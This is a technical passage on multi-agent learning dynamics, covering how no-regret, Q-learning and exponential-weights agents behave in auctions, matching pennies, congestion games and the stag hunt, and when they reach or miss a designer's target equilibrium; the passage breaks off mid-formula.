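Auctions provide the best evidence that this problem occurs outside toy examples. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is weakly dominant, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Truthful bidding is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the one the designer intends.

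Truthful bidding is also a weak equilibrium. Suppose the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. If both bid truthfully, the high bidder wins and pays the other's bid of 0.5. The low bidder gets nothing, as it would with any lower bid. The high bidder could bid anything above 0.5 and get the same reward.

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) gave these two values to software agents that bid against each other in a long series of auctions. The agents used multiplicative weights, a family of methods that includes exponential weights. Bids came from a grid, and no agent could bid above its value. The high bidder soon learned to win every time, but over 50,000 auctions it paid an average of 0.271 rather than 0.5. Three other no-regret methods gave average prices between 0.256 and 0.270. If the low bidder had learned nothing and kept bidding uniformly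 at random between 0 and 0.5, the average would have been about 0.25.

Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that this happens in the limit for two multiplicative-weights agents with different values. The low bidder never becomes less likely to bid its true value, since no other bid earns more. The high bidder so keeps losing auctions when it bids below that value, and its probability of bidding that low falls geometrically. The expected number of auctions that the low bidder could have won is therefore limited. Only these auctions give it a reason to prefer one bid to another, so every bid from 0 up to its value keeps a positive probability forever. The low bidder stops learning for the same reason as the agent stuck at 0.5 in the example game.

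A more general result in the same paper covers mean-based learners, which almost never choose an action whose total reward is far below another's. If the joint play of two such agents settles into a stable long-run distribution, neither agent still uses an action that is weakly dominated against the actions the other still uses. This rules out outcomes where the bidder with the higher value keeps losing, but the loser may still bid low, because low bids do just as well as truthful ones against a rival who always bids higher.

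These results also mean that human users can gain by misreporting their values to their own learning agents, even though the auction rewards honest bids. A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival with a value of 0.5 always loses after telling its agent the truth. If the user instead tells the agent that the item is worth 1, the agent wins every auction at a price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13.

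First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, came closer to the intended price, although these bidders have no dominant strategy in them. In simulations with values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value bidder won and paid about 0.5. It had a reason to try lower bids, and whenever it bid below 0.5 the lower-value bidder could win at a profit, so both kept receiving useful feedback. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this outcome for mean-based learners in general, but only under the assumption that play converges.

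#### When bidders do learn to bid truthfully

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about second-price auctions. They proved that mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully with high probability. Their proof assumes that each bidder's value is drawn afresh in every auction, so nobody is always the low bidder, and that all bidders start with a phase of random bids. Both assumptions give every bidder evidence against low bids.

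With two bidders and values drawn uniformly from ten levels, the theorem guarantees truthful bids 95% of the time only after a random phase of about 5.6 million rounds. In the simulations, bidders learned much faster.

Learning rates also affect whether the runner-up learns to bid truthfully. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) extended the negative result to all deterministic truthful auctions in which the winner makes a profit. A winner with learning rate $\eta_W$ takes on the order of $1/\eta_W$ rounds to learn to win every time. Over those rounds, the runner-up's total advantage from bidding truthfully is also on the order of $1/\eta_W$, so its log-odds in favor of truthful bidding shift by roughly $\eta_R/\eta_W$, where $\eta_R$ is its own learning rate. If this ratio stays bounded as the number of rounds grows, the runner-up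 keeps bidding below its value on average. If the ratio grows without limit, the runner-up learns to bid truthfully in many auctions, including the second-price auction. But whoever sets the learning rates usually doesn't know in advance which bidder will lose. If the rates are fixed before two bidders draw their values from the same distribution, the runner-up fails to learn truthful bidding with probability at least one half.

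Aggarwal and colleagues solve the problem by making the truthful equilibrium strict. In a small share of cases, they replace the original auction with a randomised one in which a truthful bid is strictly better than any other, whatever the rivals bid. One design picks a bidder at random, draws a price between 0 and 1, and sells at that price if the bid is at least as high. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.3 then misses profitable purchases at prices between 0.3 and 0.5, which costs it 0.02 on average each time it is picked. If the seller uses this rule in 1% of auctions and picks each of two bidders equally often, the average loss is only 0.0001 per auction, but it persists whatever the other bidder does. They prove that mean-based bidders in such auctions converge to truthful bids, whatever their learning rates.

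The random sales lose the seller some revenue because the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. A larger share of random sales speeds up learning but loses more revenue once the bidders have learned. If the seller must use one fixed auction for all $T$ rounds, its total loss compared with truthful second-price bidding is at least on the order of $T^{3/4}$. If it can use a strict auction while the bidders learn and then switch to an ordinary second-price auction, the loss falls to about $\sqrt{T}$. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of about 32,000. The switch is safe because the truthful bid has built up a large lead by then, and ordinary second-price auctions never reduce it.

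Some learners do reach a weak target. In the experiments of *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Q-learning bidders reached the equilibrium in second-price auctions but had trouble reaching it in first-price auctions, where their average bid was only 0.24. The paper's explanation is that when bidders try to coordinate on a low bid, every higher bid is profitable in the short run in a second-price auction, but only slightly higher bids are in a first-price auction. So if one type of learner reaches a weak target, that is little evidence that another type will.

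A weak target is also easy to disturb. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies bidders that can pay one another while they learn. The high bidder gains if its rival bids less, and a rival that would lose anyway gives up nothing by agreeing, so even a small payment can change its bids. The paper shows that such collusion can reduce the seller's revenue to zero. A designer can use the same sensitivity to small payments by paying agents a little to make the target strictly dominant.

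### Cycling around a mixed target

Sometimes a designer wants agents to randomise, as when a security patrol should be unpredictable. The target is then a mixed equilibrium. Under follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) learning, noise alone can push agents away from this equilibrium, but they don't converge to it without noise either.

In matching pennies, let $p_1$ be the probability of heads for the agent that wants to match, and $p_2$ for its opponent. The replicator equation becomes

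$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = 2p_1(1-p_1)(2p_2-1), \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = -2p_2(1-p_2)(2p_1-1)$$

The product $p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$ therefore never changes. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so agents that start away from the equilibrium can never reach it.

Suppose they start at $(0.8, 0.5)$. The opponent notices too many heads and shifts to tails, until play reaches $(0.5, 0.2)$. The matching agent then follows it towards tails, to $(0.2, 0.5)$. Now the opponent moves back to heads, and the cycle continues through $(0.5, 0.8)$ to its starting point. Flokas and colleagues cite a proof that almost all FTRL paths in two-agent zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium orbit it in this way. (A game is zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss.)

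With steps of finite size, the agents gradually move away from the equilibrium. Each update moves them in a straight line along the tangent of their orbit, so they land slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, exponential weights with $\eta = 0.1$ doubles the agents' distance from equilibrium about every 139 rounds.

#### What averages are good for

Over a full cycle, however, each agent plays heads exactly half the time, which matches the equilibrium. More generally, if both agents in a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. A designer who only wants to compute the equilibrium can run the learners, average their strategies and deploy the result.

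Averaging does not help if the agents keep learning while in use. It can also be difficult in practice. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that averaging is simple for policies stored in tables, but that it is not clear how to average neural network policies.

Outside zero-sum games, average play is guaranteed to approach only the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that no-regret play can converge to strictly dominated strategies even with guarantees of very fast learning.

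### How optimistic learning stops the cycling

The negative results for mixed equilibria cover plain FTRL, and a small change to the method is enough to escape them in zero-sum games. The best-known example is optimistic multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a score $y_a$ for every action, as in exponential weights, but updates it by

$$y_{a,n+1} = y_{a,n} + \eta\,(2v_{a,n} - v_{a,n-1})$$

where $v_{a,n}$ is the expected reward of action $a$ against the other agent's strategy in round $n$. A round goes as follows:

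1. Both agents play their current strategies and observe what each of their actions would have earned on average.
2. Each agent uses these rewards as a forecast of the next round's rewards.
3. It adds the latest rewards to its scores, adds them again as the new forecast, and subtracts the previous round's rewards, which were the old forecast.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential weights formula.

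The optimistic version differs from ordinary exponential weights only when rewards change from one round to the next. Suppose the agents in matching pennies start at $(0.6, 0.5)$ with $\eta = 0.1$. The opponent shifts a little towards tails, so heads becomes worse than tails by 0.04 for the matching agent. Ordinary exponential weights would lower that agent's log-odds of heads by 0.004. The optimistic version lowers them by 0.008, because it is built on the assumption that the shift will continue. The agents therefore turn back a little earlier, and their orbit becomes an inward spiral. Near the equilibrium, their distance from it halves about every 137 rounds, nearly the same rate at which it doubled under ordinary exponential weights.

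Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) analyse this spiral precisely in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* They define an energy that measures how far the agents' scores are from those of the equilibrium, and prove that every optimistic update reduces it. The size of the reduction depends on where the equilibrium lies. When an agent plays some action with a probability close to zero, even a large change in its scores barely affects its behaviour, and the energy falls very slowly.

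Consider a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium in which both agents use all their actions, and let $\delta$ be the smallest probability with which either agent plays any action at that equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the distance to equilibrium in such games, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls like $\exp(-e^{-1/\delta}\,T)$ over $T$ rounds, and that no better dependence on $\delta$ is possible. Ignoring the constants omitted from this formula, a game in which the smallest probability is 1/10 takes about 3,000 times as long to converge as one in which it is 1/2.

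In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) trace the trouble with rare actions to the learners' memory of earlier rounds. They built a family of games with two actions per agent in which one agent plays its first action with probability $1/(1+\delta)$ at equilibrium. Early in learning, that action does well and builds up a huge lead in the scores. With $\delta = 0.01$, the agent's probability of playing it came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision. The other action has to make up this lead before the agent plays it often again, and meanwhile the opponent moves past the equilibrium. After $1/\delta$ rounds, the agents can still be a fixed distance from equilibrium, however small $\delta$ is.

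Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem by applying the same kind of corrected step directly to the probabilities. A probability that has reached 1 cannot go higher, so the agent does not build up a lead that it must later undo. Cai and colleagues report an error bound for this method that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and otherwise depends only on the number of actions and the size of the rewards. The method is therefore the safer of the two for a mixed target with some very small probabilities.

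### What agents need to observe

The agents discussed so far knew what every action would have earned on average. Agents that see only their own rewards face a further problem, which Fiegel and colleagues demonstrate with a small game. One agent does not know whether a number $\varepsilon$ in its reward table is positive or negative, and its equilibrium strategy depends on the sign. But if its opponent plays each of its two actions with probability 1/2, as it does in equilibrium, both of the agent's actions earn 1/2 on average, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The agent can therefore learn less about the sign from its rewards as the opponent gets closer to equilibrium.

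Results of this kind usually measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the sum of what each of the two agents could gain by switching alone to a best response. Fiegel and colleagues show that if agents never see each other's actions, no method can guarantee with high probability that the gap of the current strategies shrinks faster than $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds. The gap of the average strategies can shrink like $t^{-1/2}$. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds for the current strategies and four times as many for the averages.

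Fiegel and colleagues also give methods that achieve the $t^{-1/4}$ rate up to logarithmic factors. One uses strong regularisation, which adds a penalty for concentrated strategies to the game. In matching pennies, an entropy penalty pulls both agents' log-odds back towards zero, which damps the cycle. With such a penalty, each agent has a single best mixture, and any other mixture lowers its penalised payoff. The mixed target thus gains the property that makes strict equilibria attractive, but only because the penalty depends on the agents' probabilities and not just on their actions. In most games the penalty also moves the equilibrium slightly, so it must be weaker for a more precise result. The method therefore requires either knowing in advance how long learning will last or restarting with a weaker penalty as time goes on.

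Seeing the other agent's actions removes most of the disadvantage. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for the current strategies, with high probability. The agents use the observed actions and rewards to estimate the whole reward table. They then solve the estimated game with a penalty that keeps every action in use, play the solution for one phase, and repeat with better estimates. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, so the agents change their strategies only about $\log t$ times.

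Keeping every action in use matters because playing a pair of actions does not show whether either agent could gain by deviating. An agent has to try the deviation to find out, even if it leads to a pair of actions that is clearly bad. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the result with a bound that holds in all rounds at once and is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, in both the number of rounds and the number of actions. This is useful to a designer who trains all the agents centrally and can show them each other's actions.

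### Where the guarantee stops

Even in zero-sum games, agents can drive the duality gap to zero without learning the designer's target. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes that a vanishing duality gap is equivalent to approaching the set of equilibria. If this set contains more than one equilibrium, the agents could keep moving within it or settle on one the designer did not intend.

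The zero-sum assumption is the more serious limit, because many designed systems are not zero-sum; the designer often wants the agents to cooperate. Most positive results on last-iterate convergence concern zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), and the best possible rates are not fully known even there. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) notes that there is no comprehensive description of which games agents can learn.

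The example game shows why optimism's benefit in matching pennies does not carry over. With $d = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75$, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which both agents play A with probability 0.75. If both raise that probability slightly, say to 0.76, A becomes better than B by 0.01 for each of them. Each agent's move therefore encourages the other to go further in the same direction. An optimistic agent forecasts this continued movement, so it leaves the mixed equilibrium slightly faster than an ordinary one. In matching pennies, one agent's move gives the other a reason to turn back, and forecasting makes it turn back sooner.

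## How large the margin must be: exploration, noise and step size

The theorems on FTRL learners cover a strict target whether its margin is 0.0001 or 1, but they require errors to be small enough, and how small depends on the margin. Agents that explore, see noisy rewards and take large steps may leave a barely strict target just as they would leave a weak one. The calculations below use the example game with $b = 0.4$, where (A, A) is strict for every positive $d$.

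### Partners that explore at random

Suppose both agents use ε-greedy Q-learning and currently prefer A. Each picks at random in a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, and half of those picks are B. An agent's partner therefore plays B with probability $\varepsilon/2$, which makes the advantage of A over B

$$d - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(b+d).$$

A remains the best reply only if $\varepsilon < 2d/(b+d)$. With $d = 0.1$ the limit is 0.4, and few designers would have agents explore that much for long. With $d = 0.01$ the limit falls to about 0.05. Agents that explore in 10% of rounds then earn about 0.01 more from B than from A, so they will abandon the target even if they start there.

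If $b$ is negative, A is dominant and there is no limit. The margin matters relative to what agents can gain elsewhere in the reward table. Exploration is a bigger problem in larger groups. If ten agents each have two actions and explore in 5% of rounds, at least one of an agent's nine partners is off target in about 20% of rounds.

The usual remedy is to reduce exploration during training, as the FTRL theorems for agents that see only their own rewards also require. This keeps agents at the target once they reach it, but it may not get them there. At the start, when $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, A is the better action only if $d$ is greater than $b$. Otherwise both agents first learn to prefer B, and since (B, B) is also strict, neither gains by switching to A alone when exploration falls.

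### Softmax choice and the quantal response equilibrium

Under Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax choice, agents make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward, so a larger margin directly reduces how often they err. An agent whose partner always plays A estimates that A is worth $d$ more than its other action, and at temperature $\tau$ it plays A with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/\tau})$. At $\tau = 0.05$, this probability is 88% for $d = 0.1$ and only 55% for $d = 0.01$.

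These figures are too optimistic, because the partner makes mistakes as well, which makes A less attractive. Learning comes to rest at a quantal response equilibrium (here in its logit form), where every agent's softmax probabilities are correct responses to the others' softmax probabilities:

$$x_a = \frac{e^{r_a/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{r_{a'}/\tau}}$$

Here $r_a$ is the expected reward of action $a$ given how the other agents actually play. As the temperature falls to zero, such equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In the example game, the condition for both agents to play A with probability $p$ is

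$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{pd - (1-p)b}{\tau}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the only solution is $p \approx 0.0003$. An agent that would play A 88% of the time against a partner that always plays A almost never plays it against a partner like itself. At $\tau = 0.02$ there is a solution close to the target, at $p \approx 0.992$, though another remains near (B, B). The table shows how quickly the tolerable amount of exploration falls as the margin shrinks.

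| Margin $d$ | Limit on $\varepsilon$ | Plays A at $\tau = 0.05$ if the partner always does | Highest $\tau$ with an equilibrium near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 88% | 0.0255 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 | 65% | 0.0056 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 55% | 0.0015 |

### Enough exploration leaves one equilibrium

Exploration also has a stabilising effect. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that Q-learning with softmax choice converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium in any matrix game, from any starting point, if every agent's temperature satisfies

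$$\tau > I\,(N-1).$$

$N$ is the number of agents, and $I$, the influence bound, is the most that one agent can change another's reward for a given action by switching its own action. The theorem concerns a continuous-time version of Q-learning, so it describes the algorithm best when the learning rate is small.

The proof treats softmax choice as a bonus to each agent of $\tau$ times the entropy of its strategy. This bonus works like the entropy penalty that damps the cycle in matching pennies. Above the threshold, it always outweighs the other agents' influence, and the Kullback–Leibler distance to the equilibrium falls throughout learning.

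The unique equilibrium may be far from the target. In the example game with $d = 0.1$, an agent that switches from A to B lowers its partner's reward for A from 1 to 0, so $I = 1$ and the theorem requires a temperature above 1. Just above that temperature, each agent plays A about 46% of the time, which is close to random. Slowly lowering the temperature afterwards doesn't help, because the equilibrium moves continuously towards (B, B). With ten agents and the same influence bound, the temperature must exceed 9, and an agent chooses an action worth 1 more than its only alternative just 53% of the time.

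The theorem is more useful when agents' rewards depend mainly on their own actions. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 to the reward for playing A, whatever the partner does. The influence bound stays at 1, but at a temperature of 1 both agents now play A 99.4% of the time. So the designer can get both global convergence and a result close to the target, but only if the margin is several times larger than the agents' influence on each other. Any bound on rewards limits how large that margin can be.

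Hussain and colleagues also found that making learners converge can lower their total reward. In one experiment, three agents in a circle earned a reward only for choosing differently from a neighbour. Their strategies cycled at low temperatures and settled at high ones, but the total reward fell as the temperature rose. Total reward also fell on average across 35 randomly generated games, though not in every game. A theorem in the paper partly explains this. If rewards come from pairwise interactions and no-regret learners' average strategies approach an equilibrium, their long-run total reward is at least as high as at that equilibrium, even if their strategies never settle.

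Any positive temperature is enough in zero-sum games and in games where all agents in effect climb the same concave function. The example game is neither kind when $b$ and $d$ are positive.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) obtains a unique equilibrium for two agents by adding risk aversion to softmax-like choice. Each agent plans as if an imaginary adversary could shift the other agent's strategy but incurred a penalty for doing so. The agent and its adversary have exactly opposite interests in the reward table, so the table cancels out of the condition for uniqueness, and the required levels of risk aversion and randomness are the same for all rewards. The result extends to Q-learning in Markov games if the discount factor is not too high.

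The same paper proves that this equilibrium changes only gradually with the rewards. For two agents with two actions each, changing every reward by at most 0.01 moves the equilibrium strategies by at most $0.057/\alpha$ in Euclidean distance, where $\alpha$ grows with the strength of the penalties. This makes learning predictable, but it also means that turning a weak target into a strict one by adding 0.01 should barely change behaviour unless $\alpha$ is small.

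### Telling the margin from noise

Even if A is the better action, agents have to learn this from their rewards. Suppose each reward carries independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ rewards has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a difference of $d$ between two actions, an agent needs an error of at most about $d$, which takes on the order of $s^2/d^2$ tries of each action. With $s = 1$, that is 100 tries for $d = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $d = 0.01$.

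An agent that stops at this point and picks the action with the higher average will be wrong 24% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 5.4 times as many tries. A better estimation method won't avoid the need for many tries. If the noise is normally distributed, one reward carries only $d^2/(2s^2)$ units of information about which of two means, $d$ apart, it came from, so the agent needs on the order of $s^2/d^2$ rewards.

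Q-learning with a constant learning rate $\alpha$ has a further problem. It gives old rewards less and less weight, so its estimates never stop fluctuating. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, each estimate fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the partner always plays A and the agent updates both estimates equally often, A has the higher estimate 62% of the time for $d = 0.1$ and 51% for $d = 0.01$. To reduce the noise in the comparison to the size of the margin, the learning rate must be about $d^2/s^2$, or 0.0001 for the smaller margin. Exponential weights give old rewards full weight, but they also need many rounds when the margin is small. After $n$ rounds the margin has contributed $\eta d n$ to the log-odds and the noise about $\eta s\sqrt{2n}$, so the margin's contribution exceeds the noise only after roughly $2s^2/d^2$ rounds.

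Exploration and noise also interact. An ε-greedy agent that prefers A tries B in only $\varepsilon/2$ of the rounds. More exploration gives it more evidence about B, but if its partner explores at the same rate, A's advantage shrinks. The best compromise is to explore at about a third of the limit $2d/(b+d)$, which leaves two thirds of the margin. With $s = 1$ and a 5% risk of error, the comparison then takes about 10,000 rounds for $d = 0.1$ and 7.5 million for $d = 0.01$. When the margin is small compared with $b$, the number of rounds grows like $1/d^3$, because the number of times the agent must try B grows like $1/d^2$ and the share of rounds in which it tries B is proportional to $d$.

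Noise can also push agents away from a target they have nearly reached. The stability proof of Giannou and colleagues requires each type of accumulated error to stay below a level $r$. In the example game with exponential weights, the largest $r$ for which the proof works is 0.11 when the margin $d$ is 0.1 and 0.012 when $d$ is 0.01, so a margin ten times smaller allows about a ninth as much error.

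### Scaling up the rewards

Multiplying all rewards by a constant $c$ enlarges the margin but helps less than the larger margin suggests. The limit on random exploration stays the same because $b$ grows along with $d$. If the noise is part of the reward, it grows too, so the number of samples needed doesn't change. For softmax choice, scaling the rewards does help, because it is equivalent to dividing the temperature by $c$. For exponential weights, it is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $c$. The designer could change either setting directly instead.

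A larger learning rate is not always safe. Steier (2026), in *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games*, gives a safe range for potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its action, a function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Exponential weights with exact expected rewards never lowers the potential if the learning rate is constant and at most $1/L$, where $L$ measures how quickly the slope of the potential changes with the agents' strategies.

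The example game has such a potential, equal to $d$ at (A, A), $b$ at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. With $d = 0.1$, $L$ is at most 0.4, so the guarantee covers step sizes up to 2.5. Typical step sizes are far smaller, but if the designer multiplies the rewards by 100, the guarantee covers only step sizes up to 0.025.

### When large steps cause cycles and chaos

Congestion games show what can happen beyond the safe range. In these games, agents choose resources, such as roads, that get worse as more agents use them. All congestion games are potential games, so learning with small steps behaves well in them.

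*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two agents that choose between two identical roads. An agent's cost is 1/2 if it is alone on its road and 1 if it shares. The agents use exponential weights with $\eta = 10$ and start from the same mixed strategy, so their strategies stay identical, like those of the fictitious-play learners in dispersion games. Both soon alternate between choosing the first road with probability 0.145 and with probability 0.855, because they overcorrect each time for the congestion they have just caused. Their average cost is about 0.88, compared with 0.75 at the mixed equilibrium and 0.5 if they used different roads.

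Let $x_n$ be the probability of the first road in round $n$. The update has the form

$$\log\frac{x_{n+1}}{1-x_{n+1}} = \log\frac{x_n}{1-x_n} - \kappa\,(x_n - w),$$

where $w$ is the equilibrium probability and $\kappa$ is the learning rate times the scale of the costs. A small deviation from $w$ is multiplied each round by $1 - \kappa w(1-w)$. It dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

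$$\kappa < \frac{2}{w(1-w)}.$$

For identical roads, the limit on $\kappa$ is 8. The example has $\kappa = 10$, so small deviations change sign and grow by half each round. According to *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026), the update is an increasing function of $x_n$ for $\kappa$ up to 4. In that range, play approaches the equilibrium without overshooting.

If the roads differ, large steps can cause chaos instead of a regular cycle. In a second example, Palaiopanos and colleagues raise the cost of one road by 40% and use $\eta = 40$, which gives $w = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 24$, well above the limit of 10.7. They prove that cycles of every length exist, along with an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate. This is Li–Yorke chaos, and it makes long-run prediction practically impossible when the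 starting point is known only approximately.

#### Large populations

The behaviour depends only on the product of the learning rate and the scale of the costs, so learning rates of 10 or 40, which look artificial for costs between 0 and 1, correspond to much smaller rates when costs are larger. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 with costs of up to 100 gives the same behaviour as a rate of 10 with costs of up to 1. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) shows how this product can grow while the learning rate stays fixed. It models a large population of drivers whose travel costs are proportional to the traffic on each road, so costs rise with total traffic. With two equally good roads and a learning rate of 0.1, the even split becomes unstable when total traffic exceeds 80 units.

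Beyond the limit, the population ends up in a cycle of length two if the roads are equally good. If they are not, sufficiently heavy traffic produces Li–Yorke chaos. The result covers many FTRL methods besides exponential weights, though the limits differ. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the limit for equal roads is 16 instead of 8.

For one specially constructed penalty, with $\kappa$ at 3.25, just below the limit of 3.28, Bielawski and colleagues found an equilibrium that attracts nearby play while other starting points lead to chaos. A designer who tested only small disturbances would have missed the chaos.

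The share of drivers on each road, averaged over time, still converges to the equilibrium share, however large the steps. The log-odds equal their starting value minus $\kappa$ times the sum of all past deviations from $w$, and they remain bounded, so the average deviation must go to zero. But *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves that for almost all starting points, average social cost approaches its worst possible value as the population grows. With two equal roads, nearly everyone takes the same road one day and the other road the next, which doubles the social cost even though each road carries half the traffic on average.

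#### The update rule matters

Palaiopanos and colleagues avoid the cycles by using a linear variant of the update. Exponential weights multiply the probability of an action by $(1-\epsilon)^{\text{cost}}$ and then rescale. The linear variant replaces that factor with $1 - \epsilon \times \text{cost}$. They prove that this variant lowers the expected potential in every round, in all congestion games and for any learning rates that keep the factors positive. If the update's fixed points are isolated, play that starts with positive probability on every action converges to a Nash equilibrium. In the two-road example, though, agents that start identical converge to the mixed equilibrium, so they still share a road half the time.

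Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three update rules that all approach the replicator equation as steps become small. A linear rule for rewards converges at every step size, because even a very large step changes the odds of two actions by no more than the ratio of their rewards. The other two rules are exponential weights and a model in which agents imitate more successful agents. With an equilibrium share of 0.45, both become unstable at $\kappa \approx 8.1$. A cycle of length three, which implies chaos, appears at about 12.5 under imitation and 55.5 under exponential weights. The replicator equation converges from every interior starting point in the same game, so a designer who relies on it should check that the actual steps are small.

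#### Strict targets

All of these cycles and chaotic paths surround an equilibrium in which agents mix or a population splits. Strict equilibria behave differently. Near the target in the example game, exponential weights with exact expected rewards multiplies the odds of playing B by about $e^{-\eta d}$ in each round. This factor is below 1 for every step size and shrinks as the step size grows.

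The two-road game also has strict equilibria, in which the agents take different roads. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) locates the periodic orbits and chaos of two-agent congestion games on the diagonal, where both agents use exactly the same mixed strategy. Near the cycle with $\eta = 10$, any small difference between the agents' log-odds grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round. A difference of one in a million becomes substantial within about 20 rounds, and the agents then settle on different roads. Drivers in the large-population model cannot leave the cycles or chaos this way, because that model has no strict equilibrium. At the equilibrium split, a single driver loses nothing by switching roads.

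Large steps can still make agents miss a strict target when they respond to each other's actual choices rather than to expected rewards. In the example game with $d = 0.1$, suppose both agents play A with probability 0.9 and one of them happens to play B. If the other sees what both of its actions would have earned, its log-odds of A fall by $0.4\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, its probability of playing A drops to 89.6% and will probably recover within a few rounds, but with $\eta = 10$ it drops to 14%, and the agents will probably end up at (B, B).

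## Which equilibrium is reached when several are strict

Every strict equilibrium attracts agents that start near it, including equilibria other than the target, such as (B, B) in the example game when $b$ and $d$ are both positive. A designer who has checked only the target's margin therefore doesn't know whether the agents will learn the target or (B, B).

### The starting point decides

If both agents start with the same probability of playing A, they reach the target only if that probability is above $b/(b+d)$, where A and B give the same expected reward. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.8, so agents that start by playing A 79% of the time end at (B, B). Raising $d$ to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.5.

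Under policy gradient with small steps, two agents that start with different probabilities of choosing A reach the target if the average of those probabilities is above the threshold. Each agent's probability changes at a rate of $(b+d)$ times the amount by which its partner's probability exceeds the threshold, so the difference between the agents shrinks while the distance of their average from the threshold grows. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent that starts at 0.7 still learns A if its partner starts at 0.95, but not if its partner starts at 0.85.

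The table shows how often this happens for $b = 0.4$ when both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random.

| Margin $d$ | Threshold | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 78% |

In a symmetric game like this one, the equilibrium with the larger basin is the one game theorists, following Harsanyi and Selten, call risk-dominant. In a two-agent game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. Here the product is $d^2$ for the target and $b^2$ for the other equilibrium, so the target is risk-dominant if $d > b$. Equivalently, A is the better action against a partner who picks each action with equal probability.

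Payoff dominance, a different property, means that every agent earns more in one equilibrium than in another. The target gives each agent 1 and (B, B) gives each agent $b$, so the target is payoff-dominant whenever $b < 1$, whatever $d$ is. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 0.1$, both agents would be better off at the target, but B is the safer choice for an agent that doesn't know what its partner will do.

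Learning agents are in this position at the start of training. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that deep learners' policies are almost uniform at that stage, and that an exploration reward in the objective often keeps them so for a while. Starting probabilities are therefore usually close to 0.5 rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. For such agents, the table overstates the chance of reaching the target when the margin is small, because they will nearly always miss a target that is not risk-dominant.

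### Policy gradient in the stag hunt

The standard example of this conflict is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which both hunters get 4 if they go for the stag together and 1 if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets $c$ and the other gets 3. The researchers set $c$ to −5, −20, −50 or −100. Only this penalty varies across the four games, so the margin of the stag equilibrium is 1 (4 − 3) in all of them.

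They proved an upper limit on the chance that policy gradient finds the stag equilibrium from uniformly random starting points:

$$\frac{2\epsilon + \epsilon^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2}$$

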